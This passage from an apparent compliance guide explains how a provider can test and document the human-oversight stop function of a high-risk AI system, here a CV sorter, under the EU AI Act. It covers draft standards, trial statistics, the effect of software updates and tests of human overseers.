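The main argument for self-assessment is that there are many high-risk systems and few qualified assessors, and authorities can still demand the file later and fine the provider. Self-assessment works reasonably well for faults that customers notice, but less well for the stop function, because an authority may have no reason to ask for the file until a stop has failed.

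### The draft standard on human oversight

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to the standard (Data Protection Report 2026, a legal blog). An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that the stop does not work.

AESIA's guide of December 2025 referred providers to a draft called prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since split it into three parts:

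- Part 1 now covers only logging, according to the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).
- Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on a site that tracks standards.
- Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight and therefore the stop function. The German standards body published this draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

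The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) indicates what Part 3 will cover. It lists clauses on the time available to react, on cases where a person cannot intervene in real time, and on overloaded overseers. The transition to a safe state has its own clause, about a page long at most, alongside clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. The order of the clauses suggests that the provider should first work out how much time an overseer has and then choose the control.

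According to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The standard gives no such help with the stop function.

Until the Official Journal cites Part 3, a provider has to argue directly from Article 14. It can support the argument with AESIA's guide, the engineering standards for emergency stops and the draft itself. It can also draw on ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), but that gives no presumption of conformity under the Act either. A provider that follows a draft should record which version it used, because the cover of Part 1 warns that the text may change without notice.

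The delay also affects who checks the product. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission as a substitute, for all the AI requirements. If it has applied neither for human oversight, it needs an outside assessor.

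### A test plan

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. For human oversight, one check is whether an operator can take control of the system "at any time during operation". This is hard to confirm because any test covers only some of those times. The check also doesn't cover the state the system reaches after the operator takes control.

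The provider therefore needs to press the stop under the conditions in which it is most likely to fail. For the CV sorter, the plan might include these tests:

| Condition | How to create it | What the sorter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Every operating mode | Press at random moments while it scores, writes records and sends emails | Halt within the time limit |
| Peak load | Replay the busiest day on record at double speed | Act on the stop before any queued task |
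| Recruiter's connection lost | Disconnect her computer, then press | Hold the next batch by itself, or accept a stop by another route she can use |
| Link to the mail server lost | Cut the link, press, then restore it | Keep the noon emails from going out when the link returns |
| AI component failed | Freeze the model, crash it, or make it return nonsense | Halt without waiting for the model |

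If the provider tests only whether the button sends a command, the test passes even when a lost connection keeps the command from arriving. The screen should show "stopped" only after the mail server has confirmed that it is holding the emails.

After each press, the tester measures the time to halt, inspects the resulting state, tries the fallback and restarts the system.

**Time to halt** is the time from the press of the stop button to the last effect outside the system, such as the last email leaving the mail server. The provider should set a limit before testing and count every slower stop as a failure. If 297 stops take 2 seconds each and three take 90, the average is under 3 seconds, but 1% of the stops fail a 10-second limit.

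After the stop, the tester checks the resulting state by comparing the sorter's records with those of the mail server and the applicant database. Half-written records, unexplained rejections and scheduled jobs that are still active count as failures, even if the program has closed.

To test the fallback, the provider gives recruiters the list of open cases and asks them to work from it. The handover has failed if they cannot tell which applicants have already received an answer.

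The tester reboots the server without releasing the stop, and the sorter must stay off. Then she releases the stop and restarts the sorter, and the held emails must stay where they are until a person approves them.

The provider can run most of this testing on a test copy with invented applicants, but the copy lacks the customer's mail server, passwords and staff. AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests, and these should include at least a few real presses of the stop button on the installed system. The deployer should check every server that runs the software, since Knight Capital's losses began on the one server its engineers had missed.

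Punzi and colleagues warn that providers building on another company's model often lack technical information they need to show compliance. The stop function is easier to demonstrate than most requirements, because the provider can cut off the model and watch what happens without knowing how the model works inside. Under the Omnibus, a recruitment agency that rebrands the sorter can also ask the original provider to disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

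### What clean trials can prove

Suppose the stop fails with probability *p* each time somebody presses it. The chance of *n* successful trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 trials, this bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as | Time at two minutes a trial |
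|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

To show that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 presses, the provider therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Ten test copies of the sorter running in parallel could complete them overnight. A surgical robot that takes ten minutes to set up again after each stop would need 500 hours of setup.

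The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, about one in twenty 3,000-trial tests would still show no failures by luck. A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 4,700. If the provider fixes the fault, it cannot just repeat the failed trial and keep the other 2,999 results, because those results came from the old software.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how many people use the stop and what happens if it fails. If 500 employers each stop the sorter twice a year, a 1% failure rate means about ten failed stops a year, and a 0.1% rate means about one. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but lets them choose the numbers. Performance levels for machines can't be applied directly because they are based on dangerous failures per hour rather than per attempted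 stop.

#### When the trials mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Software often breaks both assumptions, because it tends to fail every time under one condition and never otherwise. Suppose the stop fails only if it arrives while the sorter is writing a record, which takes up 1% of its running time. An automated test that always presses the button ten seconds after the start could pass 3,000 times without ever pressing it during a write. If the test pressed the button at random moments, 300 trials would have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

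Overload and lost connections need enough trials of their own. If the provider runs 3,000 trials without a failure, spread evenly over twelve combinations of mode and condition, each combination gets 250, and the failure rate in any one of them could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% in each combination would take 36,000 such trials. The provider should run most of the trials under abnormal conditions, since people usually press stop when something is already wrong.

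A second way to stop the system can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the recruiter can either press the button or revoke the sorter's password, and 300 trials of each without a failure show that each fails at most once in 100 attempts. Both would then fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, and showing this takes 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed for a single route. But multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If both routes use the same login server, one fault there disables both.

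Tests also cannot show that the provider chose the right safe state. An insulin pump could stop delivering insulin in all 3,000 trials of its stop button and still endanger a patient who left it off overnight.

### When an update cancels the evidence

A software update can affect both the legal approval and the test results. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An update that accidentally breaks the stop would qualify, but the provider will not know about the fault unless it tests the stop again.

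Even 3,000 clean trials of one version of the system do not by themselves prove that the stop function works in the next. A small change to the mail program may be enough to break the link that the stop function uses. The change may also come from outside, for instance when the company that supplies the language model replaces it.

Repeating the whole test for every update is feasible for software that can be tested automatically overnight, but not for the surgical robot. A provider can instead put the stop in a small separate program that ordinary updates leave alone. It then has to test the connections after each update, but repeat the full test only when the stop program itself changes. Testing less is an engineering judgement, and the original bound no longer strictly applies, so the provider should record its reasons. The draft of Part 1 has a clause on logging events that may indicate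 a substantial modification, which would help with this record.

### Testing the people

The trials so far begin when somebody presses the button, so they do not test whether a recruiter would press it in time. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test this.

An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training. This is quick and cheap, but the list can never be complete, because there is always another detail to add about the overseer's skills or working hours. It is also unclear how often the auditor should repeat the check. Above all, a company can meet every item on the list while its overseers still miss faults.

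An empirical test records whether people overseeing the system for a set time notice errors and intervene. It measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it needs people trained in running such studies. The results may not apply in other workplaces, and they may become outdated when the system is updated or the staff change. Langer and colleagues add that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, while companies remain unsure whether they comply, especially small ones without the resources for an AI compliance department.

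They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. This is the wrong trigger for the stop function, because "Is there a stop button?" has a clear answer even when nobody would press it. It would be better to require a test with people whenever the system's safety depends on an overseer stopping it quickly.

AESIA describes a "forced error" mode that would make such tests easier to run. The provider builds it into the system, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to produce deliberate mistakes in a test environment. AESIA intends it to reveal whether people trust the system too much. A deployer could also use it to see who presses stop and how long they take, though people who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual.

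The sample will be small. If 20 recruiters take the test and all 20 stop the sorter in time, up to 14% of recruiters could still fail to stop it in time. If the true figure is 14%, making the button fail once in 1,000 presses instead of once in 100 would reduce the share of faults that nobody stops in time only from 14.9% to 14.1%. The provider would help applicants more by adding an alert that signals when the recruiter should press the button.
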